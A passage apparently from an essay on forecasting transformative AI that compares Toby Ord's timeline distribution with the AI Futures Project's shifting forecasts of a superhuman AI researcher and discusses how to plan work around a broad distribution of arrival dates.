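The November forecast looks much narrower than Ord's, but they are forecasts of different events. Ord's threshold is AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the pace of science and technology, while a superhuman AI researcher only has to replace the researchers at an AI company. Ord also included the chance that politics or war delays AI, which accounts for some of the later part of his distribution. The AI Futures Project now sets that chance aside. Even so, the project moved its dates several years later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026, which is a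 reason for readers to keep a wider range than its latest median suggests.

A broad distribution does not imply that people should prepare equally for every date. Ord used his to show that slow projects can still be worthwhile. He gave a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. One reader accepted much of the argument but thought most people should still concentrate on early dates, because early arrival is riskier and work aimed at it usually remains useful if AI comes later. Better estimates of the components would not settle this disagreement, because it is about how to act on the distribution.
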